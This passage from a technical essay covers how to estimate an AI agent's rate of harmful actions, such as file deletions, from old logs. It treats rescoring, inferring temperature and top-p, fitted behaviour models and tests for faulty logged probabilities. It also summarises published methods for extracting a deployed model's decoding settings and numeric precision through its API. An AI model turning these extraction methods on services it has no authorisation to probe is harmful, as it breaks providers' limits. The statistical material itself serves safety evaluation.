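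The split is exact because $p_{\text{old}}$ cancels. If the log records a probability of 0.1 for a deletion, and recomputing it gives 0.098 with the old weights and 0.02 with the current ones, then the total log-ratio of −1.61 consists of −1.59 from the change in weights and −0.02 from the numerics. The evaluator would know that the software is adequate but that the current model can't be substituted for the old one.

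An archived log supports this split only if it contains the sampler's probabilities and someone kept the old weights. Without the weights, the evaluator can measure the total but not its parts. Without the recorded probabilities, the evaluator cannot measure the numerical discrepancy, and this is the case in which rescoring would be most useful. Storing probabilities for a random subset of records would be a workable compromise, because the evaluator could measure the discrepancy on that subset and judge whether to trust rescoring for the rest.

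The second term is purely numerical only because Li, Zhou and Lan had already matched the sampling settings, the reporting mode and the tokens. In an ordinary agent log, the same term would also include the effect of a missing prompt line or an unrecorded temperature.

Their measurements suggest that weight changes are usually the larger problem. Within five training steps, the effect of these changes exceeded the FP8 error of 0.02 nats per token. The effect could also depend on the outcome. After 20 steps with one training method on Qwen3-0.6B, the newer weights gave tokens from below-average responses about 52% of their old probability, and tokens from above-average responses about 69%. With another method, the two groups did not differ.

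Training an agent to avoid its failures could have a similar effect. Rescoring its old log with the updated model would then overstate the updated agent's failure rate, as in the earlier example of versions A and B.

### Inferring the number format from 20 log-probabilities

If nobody recorded the server's number format, part of it may still be recoverable from the log. Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the format of a model's scores from 20 log-probabilities returned by a single request (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*).

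The method works because a low-precision format can represent only certain numbers. Suppose a coarse format allows only multiples of 0.25, and the scores of three tokens are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The softmax subtracts the same constant, 2.778, from each to give log-probabilities of −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. These are not multiples of 0.25, but adding 2.778 back makes them so. The method searches for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gives numbers the format can represent. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, so the method can try each of them as the first token's score. If a constant works for BF16, the scores were almost certainly in BF16, because 20 values would hardly ever all fit by chance.

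Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit scores and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. An evaluator could use the method to choose a format for rescoring or to find where in a log the format changed.

The method identifies the number format of only the last step of the computation. A server can hold its weights in FP8 and still produce BF16 scores, so the method can miss quantised weights, which raised the gap to 0.02 nats per token. The method also works best on raw log-probabilities. If the server first divides the scores by a temperature in 32-bit arithmetic, they may no longer lie on the grid. Many logs also store only the top five alternatives, which rule out fewer formats than 20 do.

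### When rescoring is accurate enough

How much error an evaluator can accept depends on the margin of the certificate. If the estimated upper limit is 0.5% and the certificate's limit is 1%, the weights of failing records may be too small by a factor of 2. The table applies the average gaps of Li, Zhou and Lan to strings of different lengths, assuming that all token errors have the same sign:

| Server and scorer | 20 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
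|---|---|---|---|
| Both BF16, 0.001 nats per token | 1.02 | 1.6 | 148 |
| FP8 server, higher-precision scorer, 0.02 nats per token | 1.5 | 22,000 | over 10^43 |

Rescoring is therefore plausible for a short tool call by a dense open model, if the evaluator has the exact tokens, the settings and the same software. The expected error of a few percent is small compared with most certificate margins, but it is not guaranteed, since a single token with a gap of 1.0 would use up the whole factor of 2. An operator who still has the old server can test for such gaps by having it make new tool calls, recording the sampling probabilities, and rescoring the calls. This is stricter than comparing two rescored values, because one of the values compared is the probability the sampler used.

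Even good rescoring is too inaccurate for thousands of tokens of free text, unless most of the errors cancel. This problem affects agents that reason at length before each call. Rescoring only the call, with the logged reasoning held fixed, reduces the error to that of a short string, but the result then applies to the hybrid agent described in the opening section.

Customers of closed models usually cannot rescore. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. Of the companies that host open models, only Fireworks AI had support they considered reliable, and even so the clone scored 26%. A closed model's provider could rescore a customer's log, but only if it had archived the weights, the prompt its servers added and the reasoning it withheld from the customer.

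## Inferring missing settings or probabilities from the logged actions

Rescoring requires the old agent's decoding settings as well as its weights. If nobody recorded the settings, an evaluator who still has the model can estimate them from the log, because they affect how often the agent took actions to which the model assigned low probability. If the model is gone too, the evaluator can estimate the action probabilities from how often the agent made each choice in similar situations, or use a method that does not need those probabilities.

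### Estimating an unrecorded temperature

Let $\beta = 1/T$, and let $p_i(a)$ be the model probability of action $a$ in record $i$. At inverse temperature $\beta$, the sampler draws $a$ with probability proportional to $p_i(a)^\beta$. The log-likelihood of the logged actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\beta \ln p_i(a_i) - \ln \sum_j p_i(j)^\beta\right]$$

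Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood condition

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i(a_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_\beta\left[\ln p_i(a)\right]$$

The left side is the average log probability that the model assigns to the logged actions. The right side is the average that a sampler at $\beta$ would produce. This second average rises with $\beta$, because a sampler at a lower temperature (higher $\beta$) picks high-probability actions more often, so at most one value of $\beta$ solves the equation.

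Suppose the file-handling agent ran at an unrecorded temperature of 0.5 and made about 783 reads, 196 writes and 22 deletions. The log records the model's probabilities at temperature 1, which are 0.6 for a read, 0.3 for a write and 0.1 for a deletion. The average natural log of the recorded probabilities is therefore about −0.685. The expected average is −0.898 if the agent sampled at temperature 1 and −0.685 if it sampled at 0.5, so the log is consistent with a temperature of 0.5.

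The standard error of $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(\ln p)}$. The variance in this example is 0.133, so 1,000 records give a standard error of 0.087 in $\beta$. Multiplying by $T^2$ converts this to about 0.02 in $T$.

A small error in the temperature can still cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare action. At $T=0.5$, the fitted probability of a deletion has a relative error of about 14%. At $T=0.2$, the standard error of the temperature is only 0.01, but the probability of a deletion is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. A log of 1,000 decisions at that temperature contains about 30 writes and usually no deletions, so the evaluator has to extrapolate the probability of a deletion from the ratio of reads to writes.

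Tokens with a model probability near 1 contribute little to the temperature estimate. If one token has a model probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, about 62 such tokens at $T=0.5$ provide as much information as one choice among the three tools. A log of long tool calls, which consist mostly of brackets and field names, therefore holds less information about temperature than its length suggests.

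*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) tested the same condition on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model generated ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures between 0.001 and 2.401, without top-k or top-p. A model's estimate of the temperature of its own texts was usually close to the true value. The estimates were systematically off at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and at high temperatures, where Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the error.

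The method returns a temperature for any text, including text that no sampler produced. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference, the average fitted temperature was 0.92 for a collection of Python code and 1.10 for a collection of jokes. A fitted temperature therefore describes how a text relates to a model and does not prove that anyone used that setting.

### Bounds on top-p

Each logged token sets a lower limit on top-p. Let $C_i$ be the total probability, after temperature, of the tokens that rank above the logged one. The sampler keeps a token only if the tokens above it have not yet reached the threshold, so

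$$p > \max_i C_i$$

At temperature 1, a logged read is consistent with any top-p, a write shows that top-p was above 0.6, and a deletion shows that it was above 0.9. Rare tokens are therefore the most informative, because only they can raise the lower bound close to the true setting.

Tokens that never appear are evidence for an upper limit on top-p. If top-p had been above 0.9 at temperature 1, the chance of seeing no deletion in 50 decisions would be 0.5%. At temperature 0.5, deletions are rarer. They could occur only if top-p were above 0.978, and even then the chance of seeing none in 50 decisions would be 33%. Fifty decisions without a deletion are therefore good evidence of truncation at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0.5.

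The maximum-likelihood estimate of top-p is always the lowest value that the logged tokens allow, because a lower setting concentrates the probability on fewer tokens and makes each logged token more likely. The fitted value is therefore at or below the true one, which makes the denominators too large and the estimated failure rate too low, so the agent looks safer than it is. With a fitted top-p of 0.9, the error is at most 11% per token, but the errors multiply over a string. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with top-p set to 1, which makes the denominators too small. The estimate under the true setting lies between the two results.

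This bracket accounts only for failures in the log, not for actions that truncation removed. Its lower limit depends on a single extreme record, so one badly rescored token can raise that limit above the true setting.

An evaluator has to fit temperature and top-p together. Suppose the agent ran at temperature 1 with top-p 0.85, so its log of 1,000 decisions contains about 667 reads, 333 writes and no deletions. Fitting temperature alone gives about 0.61, which implies about 39 deletions. The evaluator could detect the mistake here because the log has none, but a log of 50 decisions would have no deletions about 14% of the time even if the fitted temperature were correct.

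### Recovering settings from a running system

Two studies from 2023 recovered decoding settings by sending the same prompt to a system many times. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, assumed that the model probabilities of the two likeliest tokens were available. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the frequencies with which the system returns two tokens, then

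$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(\mu_i/\mu_j)}$$

The formula also holds with top-k or top-p applied after temperature, because truncation rescales both frequencies by the same factor. For example, with temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, the file-handling agent reads with probability 0.8 and writes with probability 0.2, so the formula gives $\ln 2/\ln 4 = 0.5$.

Dividing a token's probability after temperature by its observed frequency then gives the total probability of the tokens kept after truncation, here 0.783/0.8, or 0.978. Naseh and colleagues use this total as their estimate of top-p, although the operator's setting was 0.9. Any top-p between 0.783 and 0.978 gives the same sampling probabilities for this prompt. The evaluator therefore has the correct probabilities for this decision without knowing the setting, but using 0.978 would give incorrect probabilities for any decision where 0.9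 keeps different actions.

In tests on GPT-2, the attack estimated temperature to within 0.01 of the true value, and did the same for top-p when top-k was not also in use. It needed about 10,000 draws per prompt, since 1,000 did not give an acceptable temperature estimate. For four versions of GPT-3, the attack cost between $0.80 and $40. The researchers chose the decoding settings themselves in all these tests and did not attack anyone's deployed product.

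In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues assumed access only to the returned text. They wrote prompts with many plausible next words, such as the months of the year, and counted the different words returned. They needed a similar model whose word probabilities they could calculate or measure to turn this count into an estimate of top-p.

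When they applied the method to ChatGPT by repeatedly asking it to roll a twenty-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 possible results. Four prompts gave top-p estimates between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but they could not check this against the real setting. They also list other causes that could produce the same pattern. Cached answers or reused seeds can look like greedy decoding, and a service that randomly sends each request to one of several greedy models can look like top-k sampling. Different users may get different settings during a test, and settings can change over time. Some of their own samples came from the December 2022 release of ChatGPT and others from the January 2023 release.

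An evaluator with an old log usually has no repeated draws to count, because most histories in the log occur only once. Probing the service now reveals only its current settings. The maximum-likelihood method can combine records with different histories, but it requires the old model's probabilities for each of them.

### When a model change looks like a temperature

Fitting a temperature works only if everything else about the agent is right. If the weights or the prompt have changed, the fitted temperature will partly compensate for the difference. For example, suppose the log came from version B of the last examples, which ran at temperature 1 and chose read, write and delete with probabilities 0.68, 0.3 and 0.02. An evaluator who has only version A, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would fit a temperature of about 0.64. This gives a deletion probability of 0.043, more than twice the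 true value, and the new agent's estimated failure rate is then 0.093 instead of 0.2.

The mismatch is visible in a long log. Over 1,000 decisions, the fit predicts 43 deletions and 241 writes, but the log contains about 20 deletions and 300 writes. Over 50 decisions, the fit would predict two deletions and the log would contain one, which is too small a difference to tell the explanations apart.

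If a decision has only two possible actions, even a very long log of it cannot show whether the temperature or the model changed. Suppose the old model gives read a probability of 0.9 and delete 0.1, but the agent deletes in 1.2% of cases. A temperature of 0.5 would produce this rate, and so would an update that made deletion less likely. Both explanations give the correct denominator for this decision, but they can differ when the evaluator applies the fitted temperature to a rare situation where the old model gives delete a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 implies 0.31 there, while an updated model could give any probability.

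Mikhaylovskiy's tests show that temperature estimates can be badly wrong when they are made with a different model from the one that generated the text. The estimates were reasonably accurate when both models came from the Qwen, Llama or Granite families. In other pairs, they were consistently too high, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models. In some pairs involving Gemma or Phi models, the estimated temperatures were almost unrelated to the true ones. An evaluator who substitutes a similar open model for a missing one therefore cannot assume that the fitted temperature corrects for the difference.

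### An average setting is not each record's probability

Even with the right model, a single fitted temperature can be wrong for every record. Suppose half of the requests ran at temperature 1 and the other half at 0.5. The fit gives a temperature of about 0.72 and a deletion probability of 0.056. Each deletion then gets a weight of 3.6, but the correct weight is 2 at temperature 1 and 9.2 at temperature 0.5.

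If the harm from a deletion does not depend on the temperature, these errors nearly cancel, and the estimated failure rate is 0.217 instead of 0.2. But developers often choose a setting for a reason. Perhaps they used temperature 1 in a sandbox, where deletions do no harm, and 0.5 in production, where every deletion does. The new agent would run half the time in each, so its true failure rate is 0.1. The single fitted temperature gives 0.039 because it puts too little weight on the harmful deletions, each of which should have counted 9.2 times.

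If each trajectory keeps the same temperature throughout, multiplying the fitted probabilities step by step causes the same error as it did for mixed model versions. Trajectories with two deletions would get 66% too much weight.

If the log records the application or task type for each request, the evaluator can fit a separate temperature for each group. This works only if the temperature was constant within each group, and smaller groups give less precise estimates. Without that label, the evaluator can estimate the mix of temperatures but usually not which one applied to a particular record, because a single action, such as a deletion, could have been sampled at any of them.

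### Fitting a model of the old agent's choices

If the old model is unavailable, the evaluator can fit a *behaviour model*, which predicts the agent's choice from a description of the situation. The description $x_i$ might include the type of task, the previous tool call and the folder the agent is working in. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters $\phi$ of the behaviour model that make the logged actions most probable:

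$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_i \ln \hat\mu(a_i \mid x_i; \phi)$$

The fitted probabilities then go into the denominators of the importance weights. This method doesn't need a server to report probabilities, and the behaviour being fitted includes the decoding settings, retries and filters applied before the action ran.

As in Schnabel and colleagues' experiment with film ratings, these estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved this for studies that compare treated and untreated people. They showed that weighting by a nonparametric estimate of the treatment probability, which assumes no fixed formula, gives an efficient estimate of the treatment effect, one with the lowest possible variance in large samples, while weighting by the true probability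 does not. For sequences of decisions, Hanna and colleagues found that fitting the behaviour model to the same log that supplied the outcomes often gave a lower error than using the true probabilities or a model fitted to separate data.

The simplest behaviour model shows why. If every record has the same history, the fitted probability of action $a$ is its share of the log, $n_a/n$. The weighted estimate becomes

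$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\pi(a_i)}{n_{a_i}/n}\,Y_i = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\bar Y_a$$

where $\bar Y_a$ is the average outcome of the logged actions of type $a$. The number of times the agent happened to take each action has dropped out.

Suppose the agent ran at temperature 0.5 and, by chance, deleted a file 30 times in 1,000 decisions instead of the expected 22. With the true probability of 0.022, each deletion has a weight of 9.2 and the estimated failure rate is 0.276. With the observed share of 0.03, the weight is 6.7 and the estimate is exactly 0.2. A share from another log would not help, because its chance variation is unrelated to the variation in this one. If that log had 18 deletions in 1,000 decisions, the estimate would be 0.33.

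Fitting the temperature to the same log also makes the estimated failure rate more precise. The standard error is 0.042 with the true temperature of 0.5 and about 0.032 with the fitted temperature. It falls because an unusually high number of deletions in the log also raises the fitted temperature, which lowers the weight given to those deletions.

The gain is smaller for rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most. If only one deletion in fifty does harm, most of the uncertainty comes from the outcomes of the deletions rather than their number, and the standard error is about 0.006 with either the true or the estimated probabilities.

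### Assumptions behind the advantage

The result of Hirano and colleagues assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how a person would respond to each option. It also assumes that every kind of person has some chance of either option. *Estimation of Causal Effects Using Propensity Score Weighting*, which builds on their work, adds that the method for estimating the probabilities must be flexible enough to capture how the choice depended on the characteristics.

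The first assumption can fail even when the log contains everything the agent read. A behaviour model fitted to a few thousand records can use only a short description of that text. If the description omits something that affected both the agent's choice and the harm, the estimate is wrong.

Suppose half of the agent's decisions involve temporary files and half involve original documents, and a deletion is harmful exactly when the file is an original. The old agent deletes temporary files with probability 0.18 and originals with probability 0.02. The new agent deletes both with probability 0.2, so its true failure rate is 0.1. If the behaviour model leaves out the folder, it estimates the old agent's deletion probability as 0.1 for every file, and each deletion gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2. Harmful deletions make up 1% of the log, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02, a fifth of the true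 rate. If the model includes the folder, each harmful deletion gets a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10 and the estimate is correct.

This error systematically makes the new agent look too safe. A competent agent avoids an action in exactly the situations where it is dangerous, so harmful actions are rarer than a coarse behaviour model predicts, and their weights are too small.

A doubly robust method can reduce the error if its outcome model accounts for the dangerous folder. Lee and Paik's method combines a behaviour model with an outcome model, but they consider a correct behaviour model necessary in practice because outcome models are hard to get right in many problems. Their theory also assumes a finite set of possible actions, which fits a menu of tools better than free text.

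### Why long text is harder than a choice among tools

If an agent choosing among three tools deletes with probability 0.1, a thousand comparable decisions will contain about 100 deletions, so the evaluator can estimate that probability to within about 10% of its value. But a twenty-token string usually appears only once, as does the history before it. A behaviour model flexible enough to treat every history separately would give each logged action a probability of 1, because it is the only action recorded after that history. The estimated failure rate would then be a tenth of the true rate, as in the earlier example with a fixed seed.

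The evaluator can avoid this by training a language model to imitate the old agent's text, but the imitation's errors multiply over a long string, as rescoring errors do. The evaluator also has no direct way to measure them. On new text from the old agent, the imitation's average loss per token, the negative log-probability it gives to each actual token, is

$$\text{loss} = H(\mu) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \hat\mu)$$

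The first term is the old agent's randomness and the second is the imitation's error. The evaluator observes only their sum, so a loss of 0.30 could come from a perfect imitation of a fairly random agent or a poor imitation of a more predictable one. When the agent has only a few tools to choose from, however, the evaluator can compare predicted and observed frequencies directly.

### A health coach with seven users

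*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* used a fitted behaviour model with a real agent. Seven students talked over several days to a health coach built on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which could analyse their wearable data. The log contained 350 turns in 23 sessions, and the students rated 280 responses from one to five stars.

In each turn, the agent used web search, code, email or no tool, and replied in a concise or detailed style. A separate classifier for each choice estimated its probabilities from features of the conversation and the user. The study multiplied the two probabilities to get the weight's denominator, which assumes that tool and style are independent given those features. If the agent used a tool half the time and wrote a detailed reply in exactly those cases, the true joint probability would be 0.5, but the product would be 0.25, making the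 weight twice as large as it should be.

The estimates suggested that always using a tool would give the highest average reward, at 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The 95% intervals were 0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198, which overlap considerably. The study also found that constant tool use would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. It divided the seven users into four groups for this comparison and describes its findings as preliminary.

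The study checked the behaviour model by measuring its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. For example, if the model overestimates a tool's probability by 0.157, predicting 0.30 instead of 0.143, the weight is too small by a factor of 2.1. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50, but the others could still be inaccurate.

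An average gap also hides errors on rare actions. The agent used email in only seven turns, so even a large error there would barely affect the average. Well-calibrated predictions can still have the problem with the two folders. The agent deletes in 10% of all decisions, so predicting a deletion probability of 0.1 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a fifth of the true failure rate.

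### Methods that do not need the old probabilities

Other methods leave the old agent's probabilities out of the calculation. Each replaces them with a different assumption:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | An outcome model and the new agent's choices | The model predicts harm correctly for those choices |
| Optimal transport | New outputs from the target agent, and a way to measure similarity | A predictor makes similar errors on similar outputs |
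| Learned world model | Logged trajectories and access to the target model | The simulated environment reacts as the real one would |

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, uses *optimal transport*, a way of matching two collections of points at the lowest total distance. It starts with human-rated responses from an old model and unrated responses from a new one. An embedding model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE then weights the rated responses to resemble the new ones as closely as possible.

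Because the weights are free, the cheapest match sends each new response to the nearest rated one. A rated response's weight is the share of new responses that it represents, though the actual method smooths this matching to make the computation stable. With $\hat g$ for the score from an automated judge and $g$ for the human rating, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\left(g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\right)$$

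where $\tilde z_j$ are the new responses and $z_i$ the rated ones. This is the doubly robust formula with matching weights in place of importance weights.

For the three tool calls, matching gives the same result as a behaviour model based on frequencies. If 20% of the new agent's sampled calls are deletions, the logged deletions get a total weight of 0.2, whether there are 22 of them or 100. If the log has no deletions, the method matches the new deletions to the most similar logged calls, perhaps writes, and uses the judge's error on writes as its error on deletions. With importance weighting, the average weight would be low, which would reveal the gap. Matching weights always sum to 1, so the evaluator has to look for large distances between matched calls instead.

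The theory requires the judge's error to change smoothly with a response's position in the embedding space. This is doubtful for safety, because deleting a report from a temporary folder and deleting it from the user's documents are described in almost the same words but can have very different consequences. Liu and colleagues chose not to use a ready-made embedding in their own method for a similar reason. They noted that two observations that differ only in a negation can be close together and still lead to very different results.

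Xiang and colleagues used OTROPE to estimate how often people preferred a model's responses to its opponents'. With GPT-4 as the target model on Chatbot Arena data, the average error in this win rate was 0.029 or 0.049, depending on how they combined the automated judges. The doubly robust estimate had errors of 0.130 and 0.088, but it used density ratios estimated by a classifier because token probabilities were unavailable. On another benchmark, OTROPE's errors ranged from 0.066 to 0.103. Errors of this size may be acceptable for comparing chat models, but they are several times larger than the 1% limit of a strict safety certificate.

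The error may shrink slowly as data is added. One part of it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of rated responses and $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the responses vary. If $d_0$ is 10, halving this part takes about 1,000 times as many rated responses. The method also covers only single responses, and the paper leaves conversations and other sequences to future work.

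A *world model* handles sequences by simulating the environment. Liu and colleagues train one on logged trajectories. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation in compressed form, and the two alternate until the episode ends. Another component predicts the reward, and the average over many simulated episodes is the estimate of the new agent's performance. The method doesn't use the old agent's probabilities, so it can use a log from several unknown versions. However, it feeds simulated observations directly into the new agent's internal representation and uses gradients of the agent's log-probabilities, and a customer of a closed model can do neither.

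Besides imitating the environment, the world model steers each simulated observation towards futures whose actions the new agent would be likely to take. The paper claims that this recovers the new agent's true distribution of trajectories if the learned model is exact, but the formula multiplies the old agent's probabilities by the new agent's without dividing by the old ones. For one decision in the running example, the formula would give deletions a share of 0.049 instead of the correct 0.2. The simulation avoids this error by drawing actions from the new agent, but the steered observations can still differ from what the real environment would return.

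In tests on four agent benchmarks, the estimates ranked variants of the new agent fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.90 and an average of 0.82 (1 is a perfect ranking). These correlations are very uncertain because five of the six comparisons had only five variants, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's own. For one version of the household game, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.

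A correct ranking also does not establish a failure rate. Estimates that are all ten times too low can still put the agents in the right order, and Liu and colleagues say they measured ranking rather than the accuracy of the values. They trained their world models on 256 to 744 trajectories per environment. If the old agent fails once in 1,000 trajectories, even the largest of these logs has a 48% chance of containing no failure for the model to learn from.

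## Checking a log and what it must record

The probabilities recorded in a log can be checked against the actions in it. The old agent sampled its actions from the true probabilities, so if the recorded ones are correct, each action should occur about as often as they imply. Engineers who reuse logs from search engines and advertising systems have built tests on this idea. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) evaluates a search engine's spelling corrector from its logs and describes verifying the probabilities as one of the most critical steps.

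### The average weight

If the recorded probabilities $\hat\mu$ are correct and the old agent has full support, the average importance weight should be close to 1 for any target policy. With wrong probabilities it settles at

$$\bar w = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}$$

The faulty log in the running example records 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for an agent that ran at temperature 0.5. With the usual target policy, the average weight is 0.89, when it should be about 1. The standard error over 1,000 records is 0.006, so the fault is obvious. The test uses only the weights the evaluator has already computed.

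In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) ran this test on more than 103 million ad displays from the company Criteo. For ads showing one product, the average weight of a uniformly random target policy was 0.982, with a 99% interval of ±0.012, slightly below the expected value of 1. They found larger shortfalls for ads with more products, which they attribute to extreme weights rather than wrong probabilities. For ads with six products, the largest inverse probability was about 2 × 10^15, but the dataset had only 14 million such ads. A sample of that size usually lacks the rare records that would bring the average up to 1.

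Long agent trajectories have the same problem, so averaging the weights of single decisions is better. If the probabilities are correct, each decision's weight has an expected value of 1 given its history. A thousand trajectories of 50 decisions each provide 50,000 weights, and in the running example their average has a standard error of 0.0015.

The test can also reveal missing records. To save space, Lefortier and colleagues kept every ad display that led to a click but only 10% of the others, which they counted ten times each. Suppose an operator keeps all 100 harmful deletions from a correct log of 1,000 decisions, but only 60 of the 600 reads and 30 of the 300 writes. The average weight of these 190 records is 1.47, and the estimated failure rate is 1.05, which is impossible because a rate cannot exceed 1. Counting each remaining read and write ten times brings the average weight back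 to 1 and the estimated failure rate back to 0.2.

### A faulty log with an average weight of one

Now suppose the new agent reads with probability 2/3, writes with probability 2/15 and deletes with probability 1/5. The log is the same faulty one:

| Tool call | Target policy | Recorded probability | Actual probability | Weight used | Contribution to the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
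| read | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.783 | 1.11 | 0.870 |
| write | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.44 | 0.087 |
| delete | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 2 | 0.043 |

The contributions add up to exactly 1 because the surplus of reads makes up for the missing writes and deletions. The estimated failure rate is still 0.043, although the true rate is 0.2. Self-normalising does not change this estimate because it divides by 1. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) gives a similar example with recorded probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, actual probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and a uniform target policy.

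As in Li's benchmark, the effective sample size does not reveal the mismatch either. It is 916 out of 1,000 here, while the correct weights would give 400.

An average weight below 1 can also be misleading, because the shortfall measures missing coverage only if the probabilities are correct. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) adds the shortfall to the weighted estimate to get the upper end of an interval. With the usual target policy, the faulty log would give an interval from 0.043 to 0.15, which excludes the true rate. An evaluator should therefore test the probabilities in other ways before treating a shortfall as missing coverage.

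### Counting each action

A stronger test compares the number of times $N_a$ that action $a$ occurs with the sum of its recorded probabilities:

$$z_a = \frac{N_a - \sum_i \hat\mu_i(a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat\mu_i(a)\left(1-\hat\mu_i(a)\right)}}$$

If the log is correct, $z_a$ should rarely be outside the range from −2 to 2. For 1,000 records of the faulty log, the results are:

| Tool call | Expected | Observed | $z_a$ |
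|---|---|---|---|
| read | 600 | 783 | 11.8 |
| write | 300 | 196 | −7.2 |
| delete | 100 | 22 | −8.2 |

This test does not use the target policy, so the choice of target cannot hide the fault. However, every record in the log must include the probability of a deletion, even when the agent did something else.

London and Joachims avoid this requirement by computing the average weight for a target policy that always picks the same action, a calculation that uses only the probability of the logged action. In the faulty log, the average is 1.30 for read, 0.65 for write and 0.22 for delete, when each should be 1.

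Sometimes only one of the two versions finds an error. In an earlier example, the probability of delete was always 0.1, but the log recorded it as 0.05 or 0.15 at random, which gave an estimated failure rate of 0.27. The count test misses this error because the number of deletions matches the sum of the recorded probabilities. The average weight of the policy that always deletes reveals it, because that average, like the estimate, depends on the reciprocals of the probabilities and comes to 1.33 rather than 1. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* recommends another check that would find this error, which is to group records by recorded probability and count within each group. Deletions would make up 10% of the records marked 0.05. The paper warns that such checks can detect severe errors but cannot certify a log.

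### Surprise and entropy

Counting works for a short list of tools, but long strings rarely repeat. The evaluator can instead use a token's *surprise*, $-\ln \hat\mu_i(a_i)$, which has a known average under the recorded distribution, namely its entropy $H(\hat\mu_i) = -\sum_a \hat\mu_i(a)\ln\hat\mu_i(a)$. The average difference

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[-\ln \hat\mu_i(a_i) - H(\hat\mu_i)\right]$$

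should therefore be close to zero. In the running example, the recorded distribution has an entropy of 0.898, but the average surprise in the faulty log is 0.685. The gap is 12 standard errors for 1,000 decisions and still 2.7 for 50, when the deletion count is only 1.9 standard errors too low. Since every token contributes to $D$, a single long trajectory may be enough.

The test is good at finding temperature errors because it checks the same condition that the maximum-likelihood method solves to estimate a temperature. It can miss other errors if they cancel in the average. For example, if the agent had read with probability 0.473, written with 0.507 and deleted with 0.02, the average surprise would also be 0.898, even though the agent deleted only a fifth as often as the logged probabilities imply. The count test would detect this error, so an evaluator should run both tests.

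Calculating the entropy requires the whole distribution, but most logs record only the most probable tokens. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the missing ones have a combined probability of 0.01, with at most 0.001 each, they add between 0.07 and 0.16 to the entropy. This uncertainty could hide a real error. The evaluator can avoid it by treating all missing tokens as one outcome called "other", with probability 0.01. The average surprise over these merged outcomes should still equal their entropy, and both can be computed.

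### Rare harmful actions

All of these tests are weakest for rare harmful actions, where an error distorts a safety estimate most. Suppose a log overstates the probability of the only harmful call by a factor of two, which halves the estimated failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the log must be long enough that about 20 such calls would be expected at the recorded rate. That takes 200 records if the recorded probability is 0.1, 20,000 if it is 0.001, and two million if it is 0.00001. A log with no harmful calls is significant evidence of an error only if the recorded probabilities predict at least three.

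London and Joachims' guarantees require even more data. With three actions and a tolerance of 0.5 around the expected value of 1, their bound requires about 960 records to keep false alarms below 5% if the smallest logged probability is 0.1, and 9.6 million if it is 0.001. In their simulations, though, with ten actions and 100,000 records, the tests almost always detected when the logging policy could not choose the rarest action in a tenth of the records. But that action normally had a probability of 3.4%, which is high for a dangerous tool call.

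An evaluator can sometimes get around this by pooling, for example by counting all destructive calls together, or all tokens with a recorded probability below 0.01, regardless of their text. Pooling works if one cause, such as a wrong temperature, shifted the probabilities of the whole group in the same direction. It can miss a filter that blocks only one dangerous command.

### Probabilities fitted to the same log

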